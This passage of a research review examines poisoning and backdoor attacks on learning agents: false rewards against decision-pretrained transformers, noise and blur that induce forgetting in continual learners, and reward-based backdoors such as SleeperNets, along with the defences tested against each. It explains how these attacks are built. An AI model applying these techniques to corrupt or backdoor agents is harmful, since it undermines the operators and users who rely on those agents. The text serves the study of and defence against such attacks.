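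A calculation shows what such practice can teach. Suppose an agent is unsure whether an arm's average is 0.9 or 0.3, and single rewards vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.3, as they do in these bandits. The agent then receives a reward of −1.5. If it takes that reward to be genuine, the evidence favours the lower average by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{(-1.5-0.9)^2-(-1.5-0.3)^2}{2 \times 0.3^2}\right) = e^{14} \approx 1{,}200{,}000$$

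A genuine reward of 0.9 favours the higher average by a factor of only $e^2$, so the agent needs seven of them to cancel one false reward of −1.5. But −1.5 is six standard deviations below even the lower average, so an agent that expects tampering should conclude that the reward is false and learn almost nothing from it.

Sasnauskas and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. In their account, the network has learned what tasks are like, so corruption that would be implausible in any real task has little effect, and AT-DPT can be thought of as Thompson sampling with probabilities that account for the attacker. This explanation relies on a theorem by Lee and colleagues, who prove that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling (the general form of Thompson sampling) if the network fits its training distribution exactly. Sasnauskas and colleagues leave open whether their training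 reaches the balance between agent and attackers on which the explanation depends.

More recent evidence counts against taking the theorem literally. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested trained networks for two properties that every posterior sampler must have. Shuffling the entries of a bandit record should leave the action probabilities unchanged, because the order of the rewards carries no information about the arms. And if a network extends the record with actions and rewards that it predicts itself, its probability for each action should stay the same on average, because its own predictions add no new information. DPT consistently failed the first test. The second requires predicting rewards, which DPT doesn't do, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. These failed both tests, even when their choices got about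 as much reward as Thompson sampling's.

Chen and colleagues didn't test AT-DPT, and its measured robustness doesn't depend on the theorem. But their result makes it risky to assume that AT-DPT will resist untried attacks just because a true posterior sampler would. If the order of entries affects the network's choices, an attacker may also gain by choosing when to place false rewards.

### Five arms and 500 steps

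In the main experiment, each agent plays five-armed bandits for 500 steps. The table gives each agent's regret, measured in true rewards, with no interference, with random shifts within the budget, and with attackers trained against that particular algorithm. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167, because the arms' mean rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the highest of the five averages 5/6 and a randomly chosen one averages 1/2.

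| Agent | No attack | Random shifts | Attackers trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

The two robust algorithms were designed for corrupted rewards. Robust UCB, for example, discards the highest and lowest rewards from each arm before averaging the rest. Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned both algorithms and reported the best-performing version of each, so poor tuning didn't put them at a disadvantage. But both transformers, unlike these algorithms, were trained on thousands of similar bandits in advance, which probably explains part of the gap between 59.4 for the undefended DPT and more than 80 for the hand-designed algorithms.

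The gaps between the algorithms were smaller when only a tenth of the rewards were corrupted. Under attackers trained against AT-DPT, regret was 14.1 for AT-DPT, 18.9 for robust UCB, 22.2 for DPT and 27.8 for Thompson sampling. Training against weak attackers also helped against stronger ones. AT-DPT trained against attackers with a budget of 1 had a regret of 28.5 against attackers with a budget of 3, compared with 63.5 for the undefended DPT.

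AT-DPT does worse under random shifts than under attackers trained to defeat it. Similarly, in another experiment, on linear bandits with ten arms and two features per arm, AT-DPT's regret was lower under its own attackers (2.49) than without an attack (3.89). The undefended DPT's regret rose from 3.35 to 71.42 under attack. One possible reason is that deliberate attacks carry information that random shifts don't. If attackers usually lower the best arm's rewards, a run of impossibly low rewards identifies the arm worth choosing. AT-DPT may have learned its attackers' patterns as well as learning to rely less on unusual rewards in general. In that case, an attacker that follows a different pattern should be able to exploit it.

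### Attackers that respond to the victim

After training against non-adaptive attackers, AT-DPT had a regret of 22.8 against attackers of that kind but 88.1 against adaptive ones. Undefended DPT had a regret of 97.9 against the same adaptive attackers. The margins of error on the last two figures are about 20, so the defence may have given no protection against adaptive attackers.

Training against adaptive attackers lowered regret under adaptive attack to 37.1, but raised it from 22.8 to 38.0 under non-adaptive attack and from 13.8 to 21.3 with no attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues advise designers to train against the class of attack they expect, and suggest mixing several classes in future work. If a designer expects the wrong class, the trained agent could perform little better than an undefended one.

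An adaptive attacker also needs far fewer false rewards to do similar damage. With 10% of rewards false, Thompson sampling had a regret of 27.4 under non-adaptive attackers and 91.0 under adaptive ones. With 40% false, non-adaptive attackers raised it to 94.3. The estimate of 91.0 is uncertain by about 29 either way, and the soft budget may have let the adaptive attackers use larger shifts. Still, limiting the share of rewards an attacker can falsify looks like weak protection if the attacker can watch the agent and choose its false rewards accordingly.

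### Goals in a grid and boxes in a room

Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested agents that move around a dark 5-by-5 grid. The agent knows only its own position and has 200 steps to find and stay on one of two hidden goals, worth 1 and 2 points a step. Attackers could raise or lower a reward by 1. The undefended DPT collected 306.8 points without an attack and 143.5 under its own attackers. AT-DPT collected 267.4 and 242.2, respectively.

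One attacker hurt the agent by raising the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3, a value that never appeared in the network's original training. The agent went to a low-reward state and stayed there. By the next round of practice, the agent had learned to ignore the change. An ordinary Q-learning agent would have valued that goal more highly. A network that has learned how to learn can also fail on evidence unlike anything in its training, so an attacker doesn't always have to make a bad choice look good.

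In the grid, standard reinforcement learning algorithms lost less reward to attacks than the transformers did. Natural policy gradient, which adjusts a policy directly, had its reward fall from 241.7 to 228.9 under attackers trained against it, and Q-learning's reward hardly fell at all. However, these algorithms had 100 episodes to learn each task, and their attackers trained for only 5 rounds, compared with 300 for the transformers' attackers. AT-DPT's main advantage is that it adapts to a new task within a few interactions.

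The last test used a simulated 3D room with four coloured boxes, where the agent navigates using small images and earns a point for each step beside the right box. DPT's score fell from 110.0 to 70.2 under its own attackers, while AT-DPT's fell from 112.7 to 104.8. Without an attack, the defence did not measurably lower the score here, although scores varied a good deal between runs.

Sasnauskas and colleagues say that AT-DPT can slightly underperform when there is no attack. That is a fair description of the bandit results, but in the grid performance fell by 13 per cent. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness theoretically, for networks that classify examples rather than choose actions. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial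 Generalization and Adaptation* describes another defence, which adds adversarial variations of the training environments to the network's original training, so it suits Xu's altered terrain better than false rewards. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the AT-DPT experiments or a direct reply to them.

### Where the correct answers come from

Both stages of AT-DPT's training require an oracle, a source that supplies the best action for each task. Sasnauskas and colleagues name this requirement as their main limitation. In a simulated bandit, the experimenter sets each action's average reward and so knows which action is best, but the owner of a delivery robot usually doesn't.

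Lee and colleagues found that DPT did only slightly worse when policies trained with PPO supplied the answers instead of the oracle. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) similarly relabels an agent's whole learning history with the actions of its final policy. Sasnauskas and colleagues warn that this may not be possible when an attacker is present. If the attacker has poisoned the agent that supplies the answers, that agent's final policy may be the attacker's target policy, and the transformer would learn to recommend its actions even from uncorrupted records.

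Errors in the training answers worsen performance even if nobody introduced them deliberately. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the correct answers in the bandits with the second-best arm, AT-DPT's regret against its own attackers rose from 24.2 to 41.2, and its regret without an attack doubled to 25.9. In the grid, a version trained with 30 per cent suboptimal answers collected 190.5 points without an attack, far below the undefended DPT's 306.8.

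### An empty record at every new task

Like a lifelong agent, DPT handles one task after another and adapts to each, but it starts every task with an empty record. An attacker has changed only the record, so false rewards in building A can't affect the robot in building B. The robot arrives there with the same weights and empty record it would have had without the attack.

This puts a ceiling on the damage, and it also affects whether the defence is worth having. Take a lifetime of 100 of the five-armed bandits, with non-adaptive attackers in $k$ of them. On the figures above, the total regret is

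$$\text{DPT: } 1{,}150 + 47.9\,k \qquad\qquad \text{AT-DPT: } 1{,}300 + 11.2\,k$$

AT-DPT earns more reward than an undefended agent only if attackers corrupt rewards in at least five of the 100 tasks. In the grid, where the defence sacrifices more reward, the threshold is 29. An owner who expected one attack in the agent's lifetime would do better to leave the agent undefended, unless the attacked task was especially important.

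Because the record starts empty in each task, the agent can't use what it learned in one task to help it in the next. All its knowledge of how tasks differ comes from its original training. It also relies on the experimenter to signal each new task by clearing the record, but a lifelong agent often gets no such signal.

### If the agent kept its record

Nobody appears to have tested an attack on a DPT that keeps its record from task to task, so what follows is inference. The simplest such agent would keep the most recent entries and drop the oldest. Suppose the record holds 500 entries and each task lasts 100 steps. After an attack on one task at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, about 40 false entries would stay in the record throughout the next four tasks and drop out during the fifth. They would make up 8 per cent of a full record, but a much larger share of the evidence about any arm the agent had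 stopped trying. The damage would outlast the attacked task, but only for a fixed time that didn't depend on what the agent did.

Keeping the record would cause problems even without an attacker, because DPT trains on records that each come from a single task. It would treat old rewards from building A as evidence about building B. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) describes the general problem that past rewards or retrieved memories may no longer justify the same choice when the task changes. A designer would have to train the network on records that span several tasks so that it learned which old entries still applied. An attacker could then try to make false entries look applicable or genuine ones look out of date.

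Some agents select old experience by relevance instead of age. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) gives an in-context agent an external memory from which to retrieve past experience. Such an agent could store a false entry about lifts beside loading bays, leave it unused in ten buildings, and retrieve it in the eleventh, the first with a loading bay, so the entry's effect would no longer have a fixed time limit. Language-model agents with lasting memory are vulnerable in the same way. *COBALT* (2026) studies how language models respond to false feedback within a single problem by giving them incorrect test results for programs they are revising.

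If the weights are frozen, the owner could still easily remove every trace of the attack by deleting the record, though the agent would then have to explore the current task again. The owner could do this on suspicion alone, without knowing which entries are false.

Deleting the record would no longer be enough if the agent also kept updating its weights in use, as a full lifelong agent would. The scheme that Duan and colleagues used, which *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation through the context, could in principle continue for the agent's whole life. False rewards would then change the record immediately and the weights more gradually, and deleting the record would undo only the first change. AT-DPT's weights also changed while attackers were falsifying its rewards, but the oracle kept supplying the network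 with the actual best actions. A lifelong agent without an oracle would have to update its weights using the same false rewards that are in its record.

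## One poisoned task that damages what was learned before or can be learned after

If an agent keeps updating its weights, training on one task can erase what it learned in earlier tasks or leave it less able to learn later ones. Researchers have caused both kinds of damage by poisoning a single task, but in image classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents. A classifier in these experiments learns from labeled images to tell apart a few kinds of object, then moves on to other kinds, usually without access to the earlier images.

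### How a network holds on to old skills

A network keeps all its skills in the same weights, so a delivery robot that trains in building B may overwrite what it knew about building A. Regularisation methods reduce this forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the classic example, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network learns task B after task A, it minimises

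$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the error on task B, $a_i$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. $F_i$ is how important weight $i$ is to task A. It comes from the Fisher information, which near the old solution equals the curvature of task A's error, so $F_i$ is large if a small change in the weight makes the network much worse at task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more.

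Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after task A, and task B's error is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 3)^2$ for each of them. Task B alone would move both weights to 3. With the penalty, each weight settles at

$$\theta = \frac{3 + \lambda F}{1 + \lambda F}$$

which is 1.2 for an important weight with $\lambda F = 9$ and 2.8 for an unimportant one with $\lambda F = 0.1$. The network learns task B mainly with the weight that task A doesn't need. But a spring only resists, and a strong enough pull will stretch it. If poisoned data moved task B's best value from 3 to 23, the important weight would settle at 3.2. That is slightly further from its old value than it would have gone with no protection and no attack.

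Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network lost its old skills. Penalising changes to every weight equally preserved them but left the network too little freedom to learn the new task. EWC preserved the old skills and still let the network learn. They then trained reinforcement learning agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to the same games several times. The score for each game was capped at 1, which represented human level. Without EWC, the total for all ten games stayed below 1. With EWC, the agents learned several games, though they did not match ten separate networks. EWC alone does not explain this result, because the agents also had a module that recognised the current game, a separate replay buffer for each game and a few game-specific weights.

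An attacker might exploit a weakness in the importance estimates. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took an agent trained on one game and shifted its weights only in directions that the estimates implied would have no effect, but the agent's score still fell. An attacker who found such directions could damage an old skill without changing the weights that the method protects most strongly.

### Noise that makes a network forget

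*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) is an attack designed to make networks forget despite this kind of protection. Earlier attacks caused forgetting with backdoor triggers or by corrupting the data that a learner replays, whereas BrainWash only adds noise to the images of the newest task. Abbasi and colleagues give the example of a home robot that is made to forget other rooms by learning about a new one, but they tested the attack only on classifiers.

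The attacker has a copy of the network and the newest task's images. It doesn't have the earlier images or know which regularisation method the victim uses. It therefore begins by reconstructing stand-ins for the earlier images, adjusting the pixels of each one until the network assigns it to a chosen old class. Then it looks for the noise $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \epsilon}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathcal{L}_t\big(\tilde\theta(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \tilde\theta(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_T(\theta;\, x_T + \delta)$$

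The right-hand expression is the network trained on the noisy images $x_T + \delta$ of the newest task $T$. The left-hand expression sums that network's errors on the stand-ins for all earlier tasks. Solving this exactly would require the attacker to work backwards through the victim's entire training run, so the attacker simulates a single training step instead. The simulation also omits the victim's protective penalty.

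In this "reckless" version, the attacker doesn't care how well the victim learns the newest task. In the "cautious" version, the victim checks its performance on that task, so the attacker also tries to keep the victim's error low on the task's clean images.

Abbasi and colleagues attacked five regularisation methods on three collections of small photographs, which they divided into ten or twenty tasks. The table shows the results for EWC when the noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). Each cell shows the average accuracy lost on earlier tasks, in percentage points, followed by the accuracy on the newest task.

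| Images | No attack | Random noise | Cautious attack | Reckless attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5.2 / 68.3 | 12.2 / 57.5 | 24.7 / 42.2 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| miniImageNet | 3.9 / 56.8 | 14.6 / 58.0 | 27.9 / 32.2 | 34.4 / 22.5 |
| tinyImageNet | 0.4 / 53.0 | 7.3 / 44.6 | 28.4 / 11.6 | 25.9 / 16.2 |

Random noise of the same size caused some of the forgetting by itself, and with one of the other methods on CIFAR-100, it caused more than the reckless attack did. Noise of 0.3 is also easy to see. With a limit of 0.1, the cautious attack on EWC caused a loss of 9.5 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.2 points from ordinary forgetting.

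At the higher noise level, accuracy on the newest task was higher under the cautious attack than under the reckless one in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and data set. But it was still at least 11.9 points lower than without an attack, a drop that a victim who knew what accuracy to expect would notice. The reckless attack caused more forgetting than the cautious one in only 9 of the 15 combinations.

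Deleting the old images didn't protect the network, because the attack worked as well with reconstructed images (28.8 points of forgetting) as with the real ones (28.2). Strengthening the penalty for changing weights important to earlier tasks reduced the forgetting only slightly and made the network substantially worse overall. Poisoning did somewhat less damage when the network had already learned more tasks. When Abbasi and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks, poisoning the tenth caused a loss of 17.5 points and poisoning the twentieth caused a loss of 14.0. They attribute the difference to the poisoned task's smaller share of the training data.

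### Poisoning one task to spoil the next

An attacker could also target a trained network's plasticity, which is its ability to learn new tasks. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel test six such attacks on three continual learning algorithms. Two of them, iCaRL and ER-ACE, store some old images and mix them into later training. The third, DER, freezes the parts of the network trained on earlier tasks and adds a new part for each task.

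In these experiments every task consists of a single class, such as all the handwritten 2s. Two of the six attacks are crude. Label exchange gives the images of one task the label of a later one, so the network learns to label a 2 as a 9 before it has trained on any real 9s. Full tensor exchange replaces the images of one task with those of a later task but keeps the original label. The other four attacks make small changes to the pixels that either pull images towards another task's label (attraction) or push them away from it (repulsion). In the "coincident" versions the attacker alters the images of the target task itself, and in the "preceding" versions it alters those of the task before and leaves the target task clean.

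| Attack | Which task the attacker alters | Accuracy on the victim task, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Label exchange | The one before | Fell for all three algorithms, by up to 40 per cent for DER |
| Full tensor exchange | The one before | Fell in some tasks for iCaRL and ER-ACE, hardly changed for DER |
| Attraction, coincident | The victim task | Fell to near zero |
| Repulsion, coincident | The victim task | Fell to near zero, with one exception |
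| Attraction, preceding | The one before | Unchanged for DER, slightly lower in most tasks for ER-ACE, higher in most for iCaRL |
| Repulsion, preceding | The one before | Mixed, with falls of up to 10 per cent and a few large rises |

Kluss and Bunzel report 4,480 simulations, though the runs they list add up to 4,500. Half were comparison runs without an attack. On handwritten digits, where they tested only iCaRL, label exchange lowered the later task's accuracy in every pairing of tasks, by up to 62 per cent. Full tensor exchange lowered it by up to 60 per cent and did the most harm when the poisoned task came first and the victim task last.

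Kluss and Bunzel tested whether manipulating one task's data can lower accuracy in that task or in later ones, and whether an attack on plasticity also increases forgetting. They answer yes to both, but the evidence for later tasks is weaker than that suggests. The two attacks that brought accuracy to near zero poisoned the victim task itself, which is ordinary poisoning. The subtle attacks on a preceding task sometimes helped the network learn the next one. The remaining evidence comes from two crude attacks that replace all of a task's labels or images, and the attacker must already have the label or images of a task the network has not yet seen. Even after these attacks, the network may still be fully able to learn. It has learned something false about 9s and has to unlearn it, which is different from losing plasticity.

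Full tensor exchange increased forgetting of the poisoned task by up to about 25 per cent, but the repulsion attack on a preceding task reduced forgetting on average. This reduction may have occurred only because the attack had already lowered the poisoned task's accuracy by up to 70 per cent, leaving less accuracy to lose.

### Blurred images and no inside knowledge

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues had already measured damage to later tasks in 2025, in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, although Kluss and Bunzel describe their study as the first to do so. The attacker in Pawlak's paper knows much less. It sees only the current task's data, has no copy of the network, and alters images with standard corruptions such as blur, without optimising anything. In a "base" attack, it blurs every image in the task. In a "bait"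 attack, it blurs only the images of half the classes, so that the network can tell the classes apart by sharpness without learning what the objects look like.

The victims in the following table used Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a method that trains a network to preserve its previous outputs while it learns new classes. The figures are percentage accuracies at the end of the whole sequence.

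| Images and attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| CIFAR-10, bait | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, no attack | 23.0 | 47.3 | 65.9 | 41.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, base | 12.5 | 23.3 | 58.6 | 29.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, bait | 17.5 | 33.9 | 62.0 | 35.1 |

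On CIFAR-10, blurring one of the two classes in a single task lowered accuracy by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 points on later ones. When Pawlak and colleagues trained a network on all the classes at once, with the same images blurred, accuracy on the other classes didn't fall. The harm to other tasks therefore came from learning the poisoned task in isolation.

The network's mistakes suggest how the bait works. After one bait attack, it almost never chose the class whose training images had been blurry, and it chose the sharp class from the same task far too often. The test images from every other task are also sharp, so a network that has learned to associate sharpness with one class will tend to assign them to that class. These wrong answers may account for some of the drop in performance on later tasks, and the network could still be learning the later classes quite well.

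The damage to later tasks also depends on the victim's continual-learning method. For victims that used EWC on CIFAR-100, the attacks changed accuracy on later tasks by between −0.6 and +1.7 points, which is essentially no damage. The claim that a single blurred task impedes later learning is based on results for LwF and a closely related method.

Pawlak and colleagues found that the attacker has to blur nearly every image in the targeted classes. Blurring 80 per cent of them did far less harm than blurring all of them. A buffer of 2,000 stored images from earlier tasks eliminated the damage to other tasks, though performance on the poisoned task still fell. The researchers call this protection unrealistic because it depends on the attacker never having poisoned an earlier task. Poisoning the first task in a sequence did the most harm.

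The damage also depended on how strongly the victim protected its old skills. Raising the protection strength from 1 to 10 cut the damage to later tasks from 12.6 points to 7.4, as one would expect if the network learned less from the poisoned task. But the damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 points to 7.1, perhaps because a network that remembers more of its earlier tasks can lose more performance on them.

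### Undoing a suspicious task

A victim that checks its accuracy on the newest task may not notice this attack. It normally tests itself on images held back from the same task, and those are blurred too, so the accuracy looks reasonable. Because the task is new, the victim also has no earlier result to compare it with.

Pawlak and colleagues therefore measure how much the task has changed the network. The victim saves its weights before each task. After training, it passes the task's images through the old and new versions of the network and measures how far the average activity in each layer has moved. The list of these movements is called a "task vector". The victim then adds up the movements from the first layer to the last. The running total climbs more steeply in a poisoned task, and the detector expresses this steepness as an angle. The victim sets a threshold for the angle by training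 several times on an early task that it assumes is clean. If a task's angle exceeds the threshold, the victim restores the saved weights and skips the task.

With the best of the five thresholds Pawlak and colleagues tried, the detector caught 85 per cent of base attacks and 70 per cent of bait attacks, and raised a false alarm on about 2 per cent of clean tasks. The sample was small. They say that 8 per cent of the test tasks were poisoned, but their percentages fit a set of 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, which would make the 2 per cent a single false alarm.

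Even that rate could be harmful for a lifelong agent. Suppose it faces 1,000 tasks and an attacker poisons 10 of them with bait. At the measured rates, the detector would discard 7 poisoned tasks and 22 clean ones, and the agent would lose everything it had learned in each. The method also requires every task to have a clear end, at which it can compare and restore, and at least one task near the start to be unpoisoned.

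### Forgetting and lost plasticity without an attacker

Reinforcement learning agents forget much of what they learn even without an attack. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in spaces at four different angles, with 500,000 training steps for each. By the end, PPO's success rate on the first three tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points. With the best setting of EWC, it still fell by 76 points. An agent that learned a model of its environment forgot just as PPO did. SAC, which trains on a replay buffer of its last million steps, kept its first skill until about step 1.25 million, then lost it too as newer experience replaced the old in the buffer. When trained on all four tasks mixed together, all the agents did about as well as they had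 on each task alone, so the networks had enough capacity for all four skills.

Forgetting this severe leaves less for an attack like BrainWash to destroy. BrainWash's victims lost between 0.1 and 14.1 points without an attack, so they still had plenty to lose. An attacker who wanted an agent like PPO in the parking experiment to forget could just wait for the next task. Attacks on earlier skills therefore matter most for agents that otherwise forget little.

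An attacker would also find it hard to predict which changes to a task will erase which skill. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody has yet quantified how forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks in reinforcement learning. The agents forgot the parking tasks even though these differed only in the angle of the parking space.

Nolle and colleagues also reversed the order, and agents that began with parallel parking did worse on the other three tasks than agents that began with perpendicular parking. One interpretation Nolle and colleagues offer is that the hard first task left a bias that hindered later learning. They later traced part of the difficulty to the reward function, which they had designed for perpendicular parking. In a parallel space, it rewarded the car for facing one particular way, so a well-parked car facing the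 other way had to turn 180 degrees. The agents had accidentally been trained on a misleading reward in their first task, which is the closest thing to evidence that a reward poisoner could spoil later tasks by corrupting an early one. This evidence is only suggestive, because parallel parking also needs different manoeuvres, and the effect of the reward can't be separated from the effect of the task.

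Other experiments have measured plasticity loss in reinforcement learning directly. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and Rainbow, an improved version, performed badly when they had to keep learning as the problem changed, because the networks could lose the ability to update their weights. Replacing the networks' activation function reduced plasticity loss but didn't stop new learning from interfering with old. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the problem was pervasive among agents that, like PPO, learn only from experience they have just collected. Several remedies that had worked in other settings failed, and some were worse than doing nothing. "Regenerative" methods, which repeatedly move the network part of the way back towards a fresh start, helped consistently.

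*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) describes an earlier finding, known as "primacy bias", that what a reinforcement learning agent learns first can harm what it learns later. The paper suggests that loss of plasticity could be the cause.

If ordinary task changes can reduce a network's ability to learn, an attacker might speed up this loss by making the task appear to change more often than it does. No one seems to have tried this. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) notes that the loss of plasticity sometimes becomes evident only after a long sequence of tasks, so the damage could be hard to trace. Regenerative methods might help against such an attack. They might also erase some of what the agent learned from poisoned tasks, along with some of what it learned from clean ones.

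### From fixed images to experience the agent collects

The attacks on classifiers change a network's weights through its training data, and an attacker could do the same to a lifelong agent. Blurring would be the easiest of these attacks to adapt. The attacker could smear the delivery robot's camera while it works in building B, or hang frosted plastic in front of only one of the two lifts, without tampering with the robot's rewards. It is unknown whether this would damage the robot's skills in buildings A and C, but Pawlak and colleagues' results suggest that its skills in A would be safe if it also trained on a replay buffer of clear images from A.

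BrainWash would be harder to adapt. Its attacker computes the noise for a fixed set of images that the victim is certain to use. The images a robot sees depend on where it goes, which depends on how the noise has affected its training so far. The attacker would have to compute the noise while the robot was moving, and the attacker's simulation of the robot's training would have to predict its future experience as well as its weights.

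The damage can also last because the robot's actions determine what experience it collects. Once it has lost the habit of using the north lift in building A, it collects little experience that could restore that habit.

Returning to an old task can limit the damage. In the classifier experiments, the networks don't train on earlier tasks again, so they can't recover what they forget. The robot resumes learning when it returns to building A. If it needs 200 trips to recover the old skill, and during those trips delivers 60 per cent of parcels on time instead of 80 per cent, the attack makes 40 more parcels late on that visit. If it never returns, the attack causes no extra late parcels there. Estimating lost reward from a classifier's fall in accuracy therefore requires assumptions about how often old tasks come back and how quickly the agent relearns them.

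Errors can also spread within a reinforcement learning network in a way that they can't in a classifier. A classifier's labels come from outside the network, but many agents learn action values from targets that include the network's own estimates for the next state. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* points out this second source of instability. If an attack lowers the robot's estimate for the corridor outside the north lift, that false estimate becomes part of the training target for every corridor leading to it.

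Methods that protect old skills could make poison last longer, because they protect whatever the weights hold at the end of a task. In the earlier example, poisoned data in task B left an important weight at 3.2. EWC would then tie the weight to that value. If an unpoisoned task C worked best with the weight at 1, and the new spring had the same stiffness of 9, the weight would settle at

$$\frac{1 + 9 \times 3.2}{10} = 2.98$$

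so an entire honest task would undo only a tenth of the distance. This calculation ignores the older spring from task A, which would pull the weight back towards 1. An agent whose very first task was poisoned would have no such spring.

An experiment on a real lifelong agent would have to distinguish damage to the network from damage to the experience it collects, since both would show up as poor learning in later tasks. It could do this by training a copy of the attacked network on experience that an unattacked agent gathered in the new task. If the copy learned normally, the network would still be plastic, and the fault would lie in where the attacked agent goes and what it tries. More exploration might then be enough to repair it. If the copy also learned badly, better experience wouldn't help, and the designer would have to restore older weights or partly reset the network.

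## Backdoors and altered memories that outlast the task in which they were planted

In most of the classifier experiments, testing the damaged task showed that something was wrong. A backdoor is harder to find, because the agent behaves normally until it meets a trigger the attacker chose, such as a sticker beside a lift door. Suppose the delivery robot learns in building A to board the slow south lift whenever it sees the sticker. Its scores in buildings A, B and C may look normal, and the attacker can decide months later where to put up more stickers.

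### How altered rewards teach a hidden response

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the observations the agent learns from and changes their rewards. The rest of the agent's experience is unaltered, so the agent still learns its task, but it also learns that one particular action is rewarded whenever the trigger is in view.

Early attacks used a fixed bonus. TrojDRL, one of the first, gave the agent +1 for taking the target action in a triggered state and −1 for any other action. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves with two small counterexamples that a fixed bonus of any size can fail. In one, the agent ignores the bonus because a different action leads to larger rewards later. In the other, the bonus makes triggered states worth seeking out, so the agent learns to take a slow route where a fast one would be better, which hurts its ordinary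 performance.

SleeperNets fits the false reward to the situation. The attacker waits until an episode is over, sees what the agent earned after each step, and edits the record before the agent learns from it. In a triggered state, the false reward cancels everything the agent would earn later, so only the immediate choice counts. A correction to the step before keeps the trigger from affecting the value of earlier states. In the idealised version of the attack, these equations hold for every policy $\pi$:

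$$V'_\pi(s_{\text{trigger}}) = \pi(a^\dagger \mid s_{\text{trigger}}), \qquad V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) \ \text{ for every ordinary state } s$$

Here $V'_\pi$ is the expected return in the poisoned training environment, $V_\pi$ is the return in the real one, and $a^\dagger$ is the target action. The agent does best by always taking the target action in triggered states and following the policy it would have learned without the attack in all other states. A learner that finds the optimal policy must therefore learn the backdoor and keep its ordinary skill.

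Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on PPO agents in six environments. The table shows how often the trigger produced the target action, and what percentage of an unpoisoned agent's score the agents poisoned by SleeperNets achieved without the trigger.

| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL | Ordinary score under SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging on a motorway | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
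| Robot car with obstacles | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% |
| Car racing | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Breakout (Atari) | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% |

The two rival attacks ran in restricted versions that could not change the agent's actions, as their stronger versions can. The ordinary scores are averages of three training runs, capped at 100 per cent, and some varied by more than 20 points between runs. In Breakout, the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the trigger already worked every time, so it altered only about 0.001 per cent of the observations.

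The attacker must control the victim's training process, for example through a compromised server. The false rewards can also become very large, so a victim who checks for outliers might notice them.

### Printed triggers and compromised parts

Later work has mostly reduced what the attacker needs. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) deals with robots that have several sensors, when an attacker can influence only some of them. Its triggers are patterns that someone can print and put up, and they worked on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) plants one backdoor through the component that stores an agent's recent experience and another, without any training data, by editing a trained agent's weights. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker supplies another agent for the victim to train with, and the trigger is a sequence of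 that agent's moves. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), which proposes a defence, notes that such a trigger is hard to spot because a defender must recognise a subtle pattern spread over several steps.

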